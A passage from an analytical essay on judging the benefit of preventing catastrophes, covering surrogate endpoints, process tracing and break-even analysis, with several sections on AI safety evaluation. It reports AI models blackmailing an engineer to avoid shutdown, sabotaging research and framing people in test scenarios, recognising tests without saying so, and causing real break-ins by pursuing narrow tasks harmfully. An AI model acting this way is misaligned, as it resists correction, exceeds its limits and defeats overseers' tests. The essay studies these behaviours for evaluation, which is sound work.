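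The counterfactual's assumptions about human behaviour are weaker than its chemistry. Growth of 3% a year from 1987 would have multiplied production by 2.2 by 2013 and by 10 by 2065. At 2%, it would have multiplied by 1.7 and 4.7, so the choice of growth rate matters much more for the later date. Chipperfield and colleagues think it "quite unlikely" that emissions would have kept growing until mid-century without some policy action, given the mounting evidence of damage. The 2065 figures assume no such action, so they are a good estimate of what unlimited emissions would have done but probably overstate the difference that this particular treaty made.

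The estimates also become less certain with each step from ozone to human harm. A 5% rise in sunburning ultraviolet should increase two common skin cancers by about 15% and 8%, if people spend the same amount of time in the sun. One study, which Chipperfield and colleagues cite, estimated that "very roughly" 2 million skin cancers would be avoided by 2030. *Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone, ultraviolet radiation, and climate*, a UN panel's update for 2024, describes large avoided changes in end-of-century rainfall from the Amazon to the Mediterranean, but each of the new studies behind them used only one model.

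### What a hazard must offer

An evaluator can use a comparison group to estimate the effect of prevention if several separate units face the same danger and some go unprotected for reasons unrelated to their risk. The evaluator also needs loss records kept the same way for both groups, and spillovers between the groups must be small or measurable. For the year-2000 bug, the first condition held well enough to show that some precautions were unnecessary, but spillovers and missing records kept evaluators from measuring the full effect of prevention.

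A computed counterfactual needs a mechanism that scientists can test without the catastrophe, and a cause that has varied enough to show its effect. The world without prevention should also be close to conditions people have observed. Human decisions should either matter little to the result or be simple enough to state as an assumption the analyst can vary, such as 3% growth. Ozone chemistry meets these conditions for the years up to 2013 and less fully for 2065. Pandemic models meet some of them, but people change their behaviour during an epidemic. Physicists can calculate the blast of a nuclear weapon, but no tested equation gives the probability that a government without a hotline or a treaty would have fired one.

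AI developers can create an untreated unit on a small scale by running a copy of a system without one of its safeguards in a sealed environment, much as Chrysler set its factory's clocks forward. Unlike the factory's computers, some AI models can recognise such a test and behave differently because of it. Even a perfect test would estimate Y(0) only for that system. The harm to the world would also depend on how many companies would have used such systems without the safeguard and how soon they would have noticed the danger and added it.

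## Judging research by intermediate results

Nobody can observe the catastrophe that safety research is meant to prevent, but people can observe much of what has to happen first. Researchers publish a method, a company builds it into a safeguard, and the company's AI systems then behave better on tests. Each of these is an intermediate result, a measurable effect that comes before the final outcome and that evaluators use in its place. Together they form a chain:

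research → adopted safeguard → better test results → lower risk of catastrophe

Suppose a piece of research raises the chance that a company adopts a safeguard from 40% to 90%, and the safeguard cuts dangerous behaviour on a test by 80%. Let the transfer rate, t, be the proportion of that improvement that carries over to the risk of catastrophe. On average, the research then removes

(0.90 − 0.40) × 0.80 × t = 0.40 × t

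of the risk that the company's systems would pose without the safeguard. That is 40% if t is 1 and 4% if t is 0.1. If the safeguard makes systems look safer on the test but more dangerous elsewhere, t is negative and the research has done harm. Evaluators can gather evidence about adoption and test results now, but the transfer rate concerns an event that has never happened.

### Tracing the path from research to safeguard

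Political scientists who ask why a particular war began have only one case and no comparison group, so they often use process tracing. They write down the steps by which each possible cause would have produced the result, then search documents, dates and interviews for traces that only one of the explanations would have left. If a company adopts a safeguard after researchers publish a method, the rival explanations might be that its engineers had already planned the safeguard or that a regulator demanded it.

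In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), Stephen Van Evera sorted such evidence by how probable it is if the explanation is true and how probable it is if the explanation is false. The table applies his four types to the safeguard, with invented probabilities:

| Evidence | Van Evera's name | Chance if the research led to adoption | Chance if it did not | Likelihood ratio if found | Likelihood ratio if absent |
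|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers attended a talk on the method | Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Engineers knew of the research before they chose the safeguard | Hoop test | 99% | 50% | 2 | 0.02 |
| A design memo gives the research as the reason | Smoking gun | 40% | 2% | 20 | 0.61 |
| A full decision log shows the engineers changing their plan after reading the research | Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 48 | 0.05 |

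Someone who starts out 50% confident that the research led to the safeguard would be 95% confident after finding the memo. Not finding it would lower their confidence only a little, because engineers often don't write such memos. If they instead learned that the engineers chose the safeguard before knowing of the research, their confidence would fall from 50% to 2%, but learning that the engineers chose it afterward would raise it only to about 67%.

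John Mayne, who had worked in Canada's national audit office, developed a related method called contribution analysis around 2000. He meant it for public programmes that nobody could test with an experiment:

1. Evaluators state the result they want to explain and what else could have caused it.
2. They write out every link between the programme and the result, with the assumptions behind each link.
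3. They collect the existing evidence for each link and for the rival causes.
4. They write an account of how the programme contributed and ask where critics would attack it.
5. They look for new evidence on the weak points and revise the account.

Evaluators conclude that the programme contributed to the result if it was carried out as planned, the causal links hold, and other causes cannot explain the result. This method does not show how much the programme contributed.

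Anthropic's recent safety training shows what both methods can establish. In tests with fictional emergencies, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training methods that reduced this behaviour and reports that Anthropic has applied them to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. The failure, the experiments and the adoption form a coherent account. But Anthropic also improved its training data and rewards in more ordinary ways during the same period, so the new methods can't be credited with all of the improvement in Opus 4.5's behaviour. An outside evaluator would also want to see the internal records, since researchers have a reason to credit their own findings.

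Kutasov and colleagues tested the link from method to test score by training copies of the same model with and without each method. This gave them a comparison group, which is better evidence than documents, but nobody can create one for the link from research to adoption. Even a perfect memo shows only that the engineers used the research. They might have found the same method elsewhere three months later, in which case the research averted only the harm that the safeguard prevented in those three months.

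### Drugs that improved the test and killed the patients

Doctors learned in the 1980s that an intermediate result can be badly misleading. People with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial was meant to confirm that this saved lives. Investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and kept the roughly three quarters for whom a drug suppressed the extra beats. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue the drug or switch to a placebo.

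The investigators stopped the use of two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1989. Echt and colleagues (1991) reported the final count in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other deaths from heart disease | 17 | 5 |
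| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them, even though every patient in the trial had responded well on the measure doctors relied on. An evaluator who multiplied the reduction in extra heartbeats by the death rate of patients who had them would have reported many averted deaths.

The statistician Ross Prentice published a definition of a valid substitute in the same year that the investigators stopped the two drugs. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), he required that a test of the treatment's effect on the substitute also be a valid test of its effect on the final outcome. Statisticians usually state his criteria as four conditions:

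- the treatment changes the substitute;
- the treatment changes the final outcome;
- the substitute predicts the final outcome;
- among patients with the same value of the substitute, those with and without the treatment have the same outcomes.

If Z is the treatment, S the substitute and T the final outcome, the last condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The condition is that the treatment affects the outcome only through the substitute. The heart drugs did not meet it because they could themselves cause a fatal heart rhythm.

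Suppose 10% of patients with frequent extra heartbeats die each year, compared with 4% of other patients, and a drug lowers the share with frequent extra beats from 80% to 20%. If the drug has no other effect, the annual death rate should fall from 8.8% to 5.2%. If it also kills 5% of patients each year in another way, the death rate rises to 10.2%, even though the drug reduces extra beats by the same amount.

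Doctors can trust some intermediate results as substitutes for health outcomes because they have seen the outcomes that followed. The Blood Pressure Lowering Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled 48 trials with about 345,000 participants and found in 2021 that lowering systolic blood pressure by 5 mmHg cut major cardiovascular events by about 10%. Each trial had recorded blood pressure as well as strokes, heart attacks and deaths. With many such trials, statisticians can measure how much a given drop in blood pressure reduces cardiovascular events and check whether the effect differs between drugs.

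This kind of validation is impossible for a catastrophe that has never happened. Every AI system so far has had the same final outcome, with or without a safeguard and whatever its test score. The data therefore satisfy Prentice's last condition, but only because every group has zero catastrophes. They cannot show that the safeguard changes the outcome or that the score predicts it.

A well-tested mechanism can partly substitute for missing outcome data, as the chemistry of chlorine did for the ozone layer. Developers cannot yet explain as well how a particular kind of training changes what an AI system will do in a new situation.

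Researchers can validate tests against outcomes that come sooner than a catastrophe. *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026) cites a study in which OpenAI simulated a model's deployment to predict how it would behave after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations, and the typical prediction of how often a behaviour would occur was wrong by a factor of 1.5. This is good evidence that tests can predict ordinary behaviour. But the method could not measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. If people sent a model a billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur 5,000 times a day, and a single instance of the worst behaviour might cause a catastrophe.

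Some researchers now choose their projects by intermediate results. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how a team that studies the inner workings of AI models turned to proxy tasks it can test on today's systems. The team finds out sooner whether its methods work, but must still judge which proxies matter for later systems.

### Testing pandemic detection on known pathogens

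Biosecurity researchers have some unusually good intermediate results. One way to notice a new pandemic early is to sequence the genetic material in samples such as sewage and look for anything suspicious. Researchers can test this method on viruses that already circulate, though not on a pandemic that hasn't begun. They can measure how much of a virus appears in the data when a given share of people are infected, and compare ways of preparing the samples. They can also hide everything known about a virus from the software and see whether it still flags the virus.

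Part of the path from these tests to earlier warning is simple arithmetic. Suppose a better method detects a virus when one person in 10,000 is infected, instead of one in 1,000. If infections double every three days, the gain is

3 × log₂(10) ≈ 10 days

Epidemiologists have seen this kind of early growth in many outbreaks, so an evaluator can estimate with some confidence how many days of warning better detection would add.

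It is much less certain how many lives the extra days of warning would save. Hospitals might have noticed the disease by then anyway, and a government might take the ten days to agree on a response. The most dangerous pathogen may not resemble the known ones, and someone who engineered it could try to avoid the features the software checks for. The tests are therefore a sound way to choose between two sequencing methods, but they are poorly suited to deciding whether sequencing deserves more money than ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in the air.

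Tests on natural viruses have one advantage over tests on AI models, which is that a virus cannot recognise a test.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that good results on today's AI systems cannot establish that a method will work on a superhuman one. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) divides AI development into the time before any system could kill everyone and the time after. Developers can study and repair failures in the first period, but nobody would survive a failure in the second to repair it. Everything developers know about their methods will come from the first period, and those methods must work the first time that failure would be fatal, which Yudkowsky calls the first critical try.

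The argument also depends on later conditions differing from earlier ones in ways that matter. A system too weak to seize control gains little by trying, so its good behaviour is consistent with both good and bad aims. A stronger system has options no earlier system had and can better tell whether an opportunity is real. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, and do not understand the result. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repair.

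In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he rejects the idea that researchers can learn nothing useful from earlier failures. On this view, weaker systems will deceive people or resist control clumsily enough to be caught. If developers release stronger systems in small steps, each new system will closely resemble one they have already studied.

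Even with small steps, a system at some point becomes able to seize control, and no earlier test could have given it a real chance to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares are right about this, and the same missing trial prevents anyone from applying Prentice's criteria. But lessons from earlier tests may still carry over without that trial. In 1945, American physicists were confident enough in the simple design of their uranium bomb that the military used it on Hiroshima without a full test, though they tested the more complicated plutonium design before it was used. People can sometimes succeed on a first try when they understand the mechanism well, and the disagreement about AI is largely over whether researchers will understand it well enough in time.

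The two views imply different things about transfer:

| Observation | If earlier failures teach developers enough | If methods fail at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A fix meets an unfamiliar test | It usually still works | It may work while systems are weak |
| Developers apply the fix to stronger models | Its effect holds or fades visibly | Its effect seems to hold until the systems have real power |
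| Developers learn of a failure | It becomes rarer in later models | It returns in other forms |
| Models move from tests to real use | Their behaviour stays similar | Their behaviour diverges as they learn to recognise tests |

Good transfer between today's tests is weak evidence for Christiano's view because Yudkowsky and Soares's view allows it too. Suppose its probability is 80% on Christiano's view and 50% on theirs. Finding good transfer would then favour Christiano's view by a factor of 1.6, while finding poor transfer would favour Yudkowsky and Soares's by a factor of 0.50/0.20, or 2.5. If today's fixes don't work even on slightly different tests, we have little reason to expect them to work on much stronger systems.

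evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, illustrates how the same evidence can support both confidence and worry. Hubinger thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned" and remains very worried about future ones.

### How far alignment training carries over

Kutasov and colleagues ran the most direct test of transfer. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional emergencies. The amounts of training text are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

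| Training examples | Amount | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None of those below | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptations like those in the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

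Training on situations like the test improved the score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so the transfer rate was close to zero. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Anthropic had trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, this way. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which never had that training.

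The examples of advice transferred much better, even though they show a person facing the dilemma and the AI only giving advice, while in the test the AI itself can act. Training on 3 million tokens of advice raised the test score as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the resulting model also did best overall on an older version of the audit. When the researchers skipped the step where Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should act and why, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

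In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of such documents persisted through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

These results suggest that learning from one situation can help in another. They also show how much the outcome depends on details that shouldn't matter. Sonnet 4, for example, misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with small and medium-sized models, and they say their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to act catastrophically. The audits are themselves intermediate results, so the experiments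 measure transfer from one test to another.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found good transfer for a wider set of problems. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, all ten failures already had public tests, which don't exist for a failure that nobody has described yet.

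Anthropic's wider experience is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, who looked for methods that transferred and found that the most obvious one did not. An evaluator who sees an improved score but no results from unfamiliar tests should therefore expect much less improvement elsewhere.

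The break-ins of 2026 are evidence from outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them partly to biased reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, which the company had described in reports on earlier models. Its tests had therefore revealed real weaknesses in advance, as Christiano would expect, but the company had not removed them before they caused trouble. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic afterwards reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. Developers can learn from failures they survive, but these failures led to a slowdown only after they had reached real computers.

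Models that recognise tests make all such evidence harder to interpret. *AI safety at the frontier* describes an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 that translated the model's internal activity into words. In 10 of 16 evaluations, signs that the model suspected a test exceeded a 5% threshold, compared with a background level of 4% in ordinary use. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned the suspicion. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model and disagreed mainly about whether the company's alignment tests were sensitive enough, partly for this reason.

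Reading models' written reasoning may become less useful too. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less informative than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test would get the same score as one that always behaves well. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this problem to get worse as models improve. Researchers can still look for it by checking whether behaviour changes when they make tests more realistic or alter the internal signals linked to suspicion.

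### Who gets the credit for a low risk

Even if evaluators agreed that the current risk is low, they would still have to decide what made it low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of July, gives several reasons: the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. If such pervasive misalignment existed, Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

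In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not with all the reasons. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their fairly light review relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

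Their judgement matters for averted burden because the risk is a product:

risk = chance that a model could cause a catastrophe × chance that it would try × chance that safeguards fail

Suppose alignment training cuts the chance that a capable model would try from 40% to 10%, and safeguards fail half the time. The benefit of the training depends on how likely the model is to be capable in the first place:

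| | Weak models | Strong models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being capable of a catastrophe | 0.1% | 50% |
| Risk without alignment training | 0.02% | 10% |
| Risk with alignment training | 0.005% | 2.5% |
| Risk averted by the training | 0.015 percentage points | 7.5 percentage points |

The training removes three quarters of the risk in both cases, but it averts 500 times as much for the strong models. Flu vaccination likewise averted fewer illnesses in a mild season. If METR is right, alignment research deserves little credit for the absence of a catastrophe in 2026, even if it works well. Its main value would come later, and only if it still works on stronger models. The training would avert nothing if those models would still try 40% of the time after it.

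Credit is also hard to divide when protections overlap. Suppose a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, and the safeguards would have stopped it anyway. Removing either protection alone would change nothing, so each has a counterfactual contribution of zero, although the two together avert the whole risk. This is the reverse of the earlier vaccine example, in which the contributions added up to 200%.

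Limited AI capability counts as a preventive measure only if someone deliberately limits it, and it may not last. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of the largely software tasks that AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. An evaluator who attributes today's safety to weak models therefore needs to know when they will stop being weak. The paper also found that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure, which makes tests for that point less reliable.

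Developers have tried to deal with this by choosing warning thresholds in advance, but people can disagree about whether a model has crossed one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control, and that good scores may only mean that training taught the models to game the tests. Outside reviewers could investigate this if companies disclosed which tests, or close variants of them, they had used in training.

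## Break-even analysis and the size of the loss

A foundation that can't measure how far a research programme lowers the risk of catastrophe can still calculate how far the programme would have to lower it to be worth the money. In this method, called break-even analysis, the analyst solves for the value of the unknown input at which benefits equal costs, then judges whether the true value is likely to be higher. Regulators use it for terrorism and financial crises, where there are few past events to count. It gives less guidance when the loss is so large that almost any preventive measure passes.

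### Solving for the unknown input

Suppose a measure costs C and lowers the probability of an event by Δp, and the event would cause a loss worth L in money. The expected averted burden is Δp × L, so the measure repays its cost if

Δp × L > C, which means Δp > C/L

If a flood barrier costs $10 million a year and the flood would do $2 billion of damage, the barrier has to lower the yearly chance of the flood by 10 million/2 billion, or half a percentage point, to break even. If such floods have happened about once in 50 years, the yearly chance is 2%. The barrier must then stop a quarter of them, and engineers can judge whether that is realistic.

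An analyst who already has an estimate of the expected yearly loss, B = p × L, can calculate the required proportional reduction directly as C/B. This method needs the base rate, p, at the start to work out the expected loss. An analyst who uses C/L needs the base rate at the end, to judge whether the required reduction is modest. A reduction of half a percentage point would remove a quarter of a 2% risk but more than four-fifths of a 0.6% risk.

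### What a US border rule had to achieve

In 2007 the US government planned to make citizens show a passport or similar document when they returned by land from Canada or Mexico. The rule was mainly meant to keep out terrorists, but officials had no way to estimate how many attacks it would prevent. In a RAND Corporation study, *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, LaTourrette and Willis (2007) calculated how many attacks the rule would need to prevent.

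The expected loss came from a model that the firm Risk Management Solutions had built for insurers. The model combines dozens of types of attack with several thousand possible targets. Physical modelling gives the damage from each attack, and a panel of experts estimates the probabilities twice a year. The model's standard estimate was 450 deaths a year, about 8,350 injuries and $1.3 billion of damage to property and business. That many deaths is equivalent to an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 every six or seven years.

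At $3 million per death, and with a modest allowance for injuries, the expected loss came to $2.7 billion a year. At $6 million per death, and with higher values for injuries, it was $5.2 billion. The version of the rule that officials preferred would cost $360 million a year, so the required reduction in terrorism losses was

360 million/5.2 billion ≈ 7% to 360 million/2.7 billion ≈ 13%

If the true expected loss was half as large, the requirement doubled to 14–26%. The table also includes a lower valuation that counts only medical costs and lost work:

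| How the analyst values casualties | Half the standard risk | Standard risk | Twice the standard risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs and lost work only | 35% | 17% | 8.7% |
| $3 million per death, low values for injuries | 26% | 13% | 6.6% |
| $6 million per death, high values for injuries | 14% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

The requirement therefore varies tenfold, mostly because of the base rate and the value of a life, the inputs that break-even analysis was supposed to make less important. The fourfold range of risk was also a guess, which LaTourrette and Willis made because they could not properly characterise the uncertainty in the model.

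They stress that the result is only what the rule "needs to achieve, not what it actually will achieve". The 7–13% applies to all terrorism losses in the United States, but a document check at the land border can only stop attacks by people who cross it. Whether the figure was realistic therefore depends partly on how much of the expected loss came from such attacks. If they made up half, the rule had to prevent 14–26% of them to break even. If they made up a tenth, it had to prevent at least 70%, and if the 13% figure is right, it could not have repaid its cost even by preventing them all.

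LaTourrette and Willis also did the calculation for a single type of attack, the detonation of a nuclear device in a city. With an average loss of $42 billion and a slightly higher cost for the rule, the rule would break even if it prevented one detonation every 100 years. With the model's largest loss, $625 billion, preventing one every 1,400 to 1,500 years would be enough. The larger loss reduces the effect needed to break even without making the rule any better at stopping terrorists. Nobody could observe an effect that small.

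### Sunstein's case for the method and Farber's objections

From 2009 to 2012, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, defends break-even analysis as a discipline for officials who would otherwise decide by intuition. An official who can't say what a rule is worth may still be confident that it is worth at least, or at most, a certain amount. The rule passes if the minimum is above its cost and fails if the maximum is below it.

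The US Justice Department used break-even analysis to assess a rule against rape in prisons. The rule cost about $470 million a year, and the department valued preventing one rape at several hundred thousand dollars, based partly on compensation awards. It calculated that the rule would break even if it prevented 1,671 rapes a year, about 1% of the total. Sunstein approves of the approach but thinks the department should have explained why it expected to prevent that many. The department could at least compare that number with a very large number of recorded and estimated cases.

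A regulator trying to prevent a financial crisis has far fewer cases. If a crisis would cost $1 trillion and a rule costs $5 billion, the rule must lower the probability of a crisis by at least 1 in 200 to break even. When officials cannot estimate either a lower or an upper bound on the rule's effect, Sunstein recommends a "conditional justification", which states the assumptions under which the rule would be worthwhile. Critics say that the officials might as well flip a coin. Sunstein concedes that this objection has considerable force, but replies that stating the assumptions shows which information is missing and lets others test those assumptions later.

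In the article, Sunstein estimates the unmeasured benefit of rear-view cameras by assuming that easier parking is worth $30 per car, and multiplies this by 60,000 cars to get $180 million. The correct product is $1.8 million, and a benefit of $180 million would require six million cars. Readers can find this error because the article states its assumptions, but they could not check an official's bare assertion that the cameras were worth their cost.

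In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) doubts that officials can judge a floor or ceiling when they can't judge the estimate itself. They are likely to draw the range too narrowly and leave out improbable disasters. Agencies failed to allow for terrorists flying airliners into buildings, a massive blowout at a deep-water oil well and a tsunami that caused reactors to melt down before these events happened. Each year without a disaster after an approval also encourages officials to treat a small risk as zero.

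Ignoring a small chance of a very large loss can reverse the conclusion about whether a measure is worth its cost. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and has a 95% chance of averting $100 million of harm and a 5% chance of averting $50 billion. An official who asks whether the benefit will probably exceed the cost would reject it. But the expected benefit is 0.95 × $0.1 billion + 0.05 × $50 billion, or about $2.6 billion, which is more than twice the cost.

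Farber also notices that the method invites a yes-or-no decision. The prison rule passed the break-even test so easily that several commentators asked for a stricter one, but the Justice Department declined. A measure can repay its cost and still be worse than another version of the measure or another use of the money. This matters to funders with fixed budgets, who usually can't afford every proposal that passes.

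One alternative Farber suggests is to average the best and worst expected results, weighted by how cautious the decision-maker wants to be. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion, and two theories of the hazard imply that it is worth $1 billion or $100 billion. The weighted average exceeds the cost if the higher value gets a weight of more than 1/11. This keeps the extreme case in the calculation, but people who disagree about the theories will now disagree about the weight.

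Neither writer has evidence that one method leads to better decisions. Farber points out that Sunstein cites no experiments comparing break-even analysis with other methods, and no later studies showing that rules that passed the test delivered the required benefits. Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomes break-even analysis unless it draws effort away from measuring benefits properly. That risk is greatest where measurement is possible but slow. For an unprecedented catastrophe, the claim that holds up best is Sunstein's modest one that the analysis records what a decision depends on, even when it cannot settle the decision.

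### A case that counts only people alive today

To calculate the break-even point for a catastrophe, analysts have to put a value on the deaths. US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay to avoid small risks. In Sunstein's example, people will each pay $90 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, so the value is $9 million, the total that 100,000 of them would pay to prevent one expected death. The figure does not measure what anyone would pay to avoid certain death. Multiplying it by five billion deaths gives about 400 times the world's yearly output, which nobody could pay. Analysts can still reasonably use the $9 million figure for a measure that lowers everyone's risk slightly.

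In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use it to argue that the US government spends far too little on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) into a total risk of 17% a century, or about 1.85% a decade.

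Their proposed measures include vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring of waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They put the cost at less than $400 billion over ten years and calculate the benefit in steps:

1. The measures lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. With a world population below nine billion, an American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The measures therefore lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
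3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
4. At $7 million each, the low end of the range the US Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them is about $517 billion. The programme costs about $1,200 per person and buys a reduction in risk worth roughly $2,000, or $1,600 if only people alive today count. The calculation excludes deaths in other countries.

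Most of these inputs are cautious. With a higher value per life, a lower discount rate and a larger reduction in risk, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost. But the 0.1-point reduction in risk is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit everything we know about our own, and they find it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them, which they call a low bar.

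It looks higher as a share of the risk. Counting only living Americans, the programme breaks even at a reduction of

0.1 × 400/517 ≈ 0.077 percentage points

This is about 4% of the 1.85% risk that Shulman and Thornley assume for the decade. If the true risk were ten times lower, the same measures would have to remove 42% of it to break even. The result of the border study is just as sensitive to the assumed risk, and AI experts and superforecasters already differ about eightfold in their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. Shulman and Thornley are right that a break-even argument doesn't need exact probabilities, but the risk must still be above a certain level, and people disagree about whether it is.

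The pandemic measures have a second justification that avoids this dispute. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and note that pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly probability from 1% to 0.8% would then be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. This base rate is observed, although it comes from very few events. Cutting the risk by a fifth is also much more demanding than cutting it by 4%, but researchers can test vaccines and detection methods on existing diseases.

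AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the $400 billion. At the same values, that spending would break even if it lowered the decade's risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 50,000, a five-hundredth of the AI risk that Ord's figure implies. Even if that risk were 100 times lower, the spending would break even by removing less than a fifth of it. The calculation gives no evidence that the research works, but anyone who rejects the spending on grounds of cost has to argue either that the risk is extremely small or that the research hardly reduces it.

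### What happens when future generations count

Extinction would also prevent every later human life. If those lives count, the loss is so large that the required reduction almost vanishes. The table shows the break-even point for a $1 billion programme at $7 million a life, with an invented figure for future people:

| Lives that a catastrophe would cost | Value of the loss | Break-even reduction in probability |
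|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $70 billion | 1 in 70 |
| 1 million | $7 trillion | 1 in 7,000 |
| 5 billion | $35,000 trillion | 1 in 35 million |
| A million billion, mostly in the future | $7 billion trillion | 1 in 7 trillion |

Nobody can tell whether a conference, a research grant or a new treaty lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 7 trillion. A supporter of any of them can claim that it does, and no evidence could refute the claim, so the break-even test no longer separates good programmes from bad ones. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, an essay that defends counting future people, accepts that doing so would make even a small cut in extinction risk outweigh all other values.

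Shulman and Thornley object that this argument "overshoots". It would justify paying researchers large salaries not to develop slightly risky technologies, or building underground colonies whose residents never leave, all funded by cuts to pensions and medical care. They think voters would reject such a policy, and recommend that even people who care most about the distant future ask governments only for measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

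An enormous loss also makes mistakes about the direction of an effect more serious. If the loss is so large that lowering the risk by 1 in 7 trillion justifies a programme, raising the risk by the same amount is enough reason to reject one. Some people worried about asteroids oppose research on deflecting them, because the same technology could steer an asteroid towards the Earth. If an evaluator can't tell whether such research raises or lowers the risk, a larger estimate of the loss doesn't help them judge whether the research is worthwhile.

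When a funder compares two programmes against the same catastrophe, the value of the loss, L, cancels out. Benefit per dollar is Δp × L/C, so the better programme is the one with the larger Δp/C. The funder can therefore use the value of future generations to choose between spending on extinction and spending on malaria, but not to choose between two AI safety grants. That choice requires estimates of how much each grant reduces the risk.

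### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2008) argued that cost-benefit analysis can fail when a possible disaster is large enough, even if the probability of disasters falls steadily as their size increases. He called this result a dismal theorem, and it combines an assumption about poverty with an observation about statistics.

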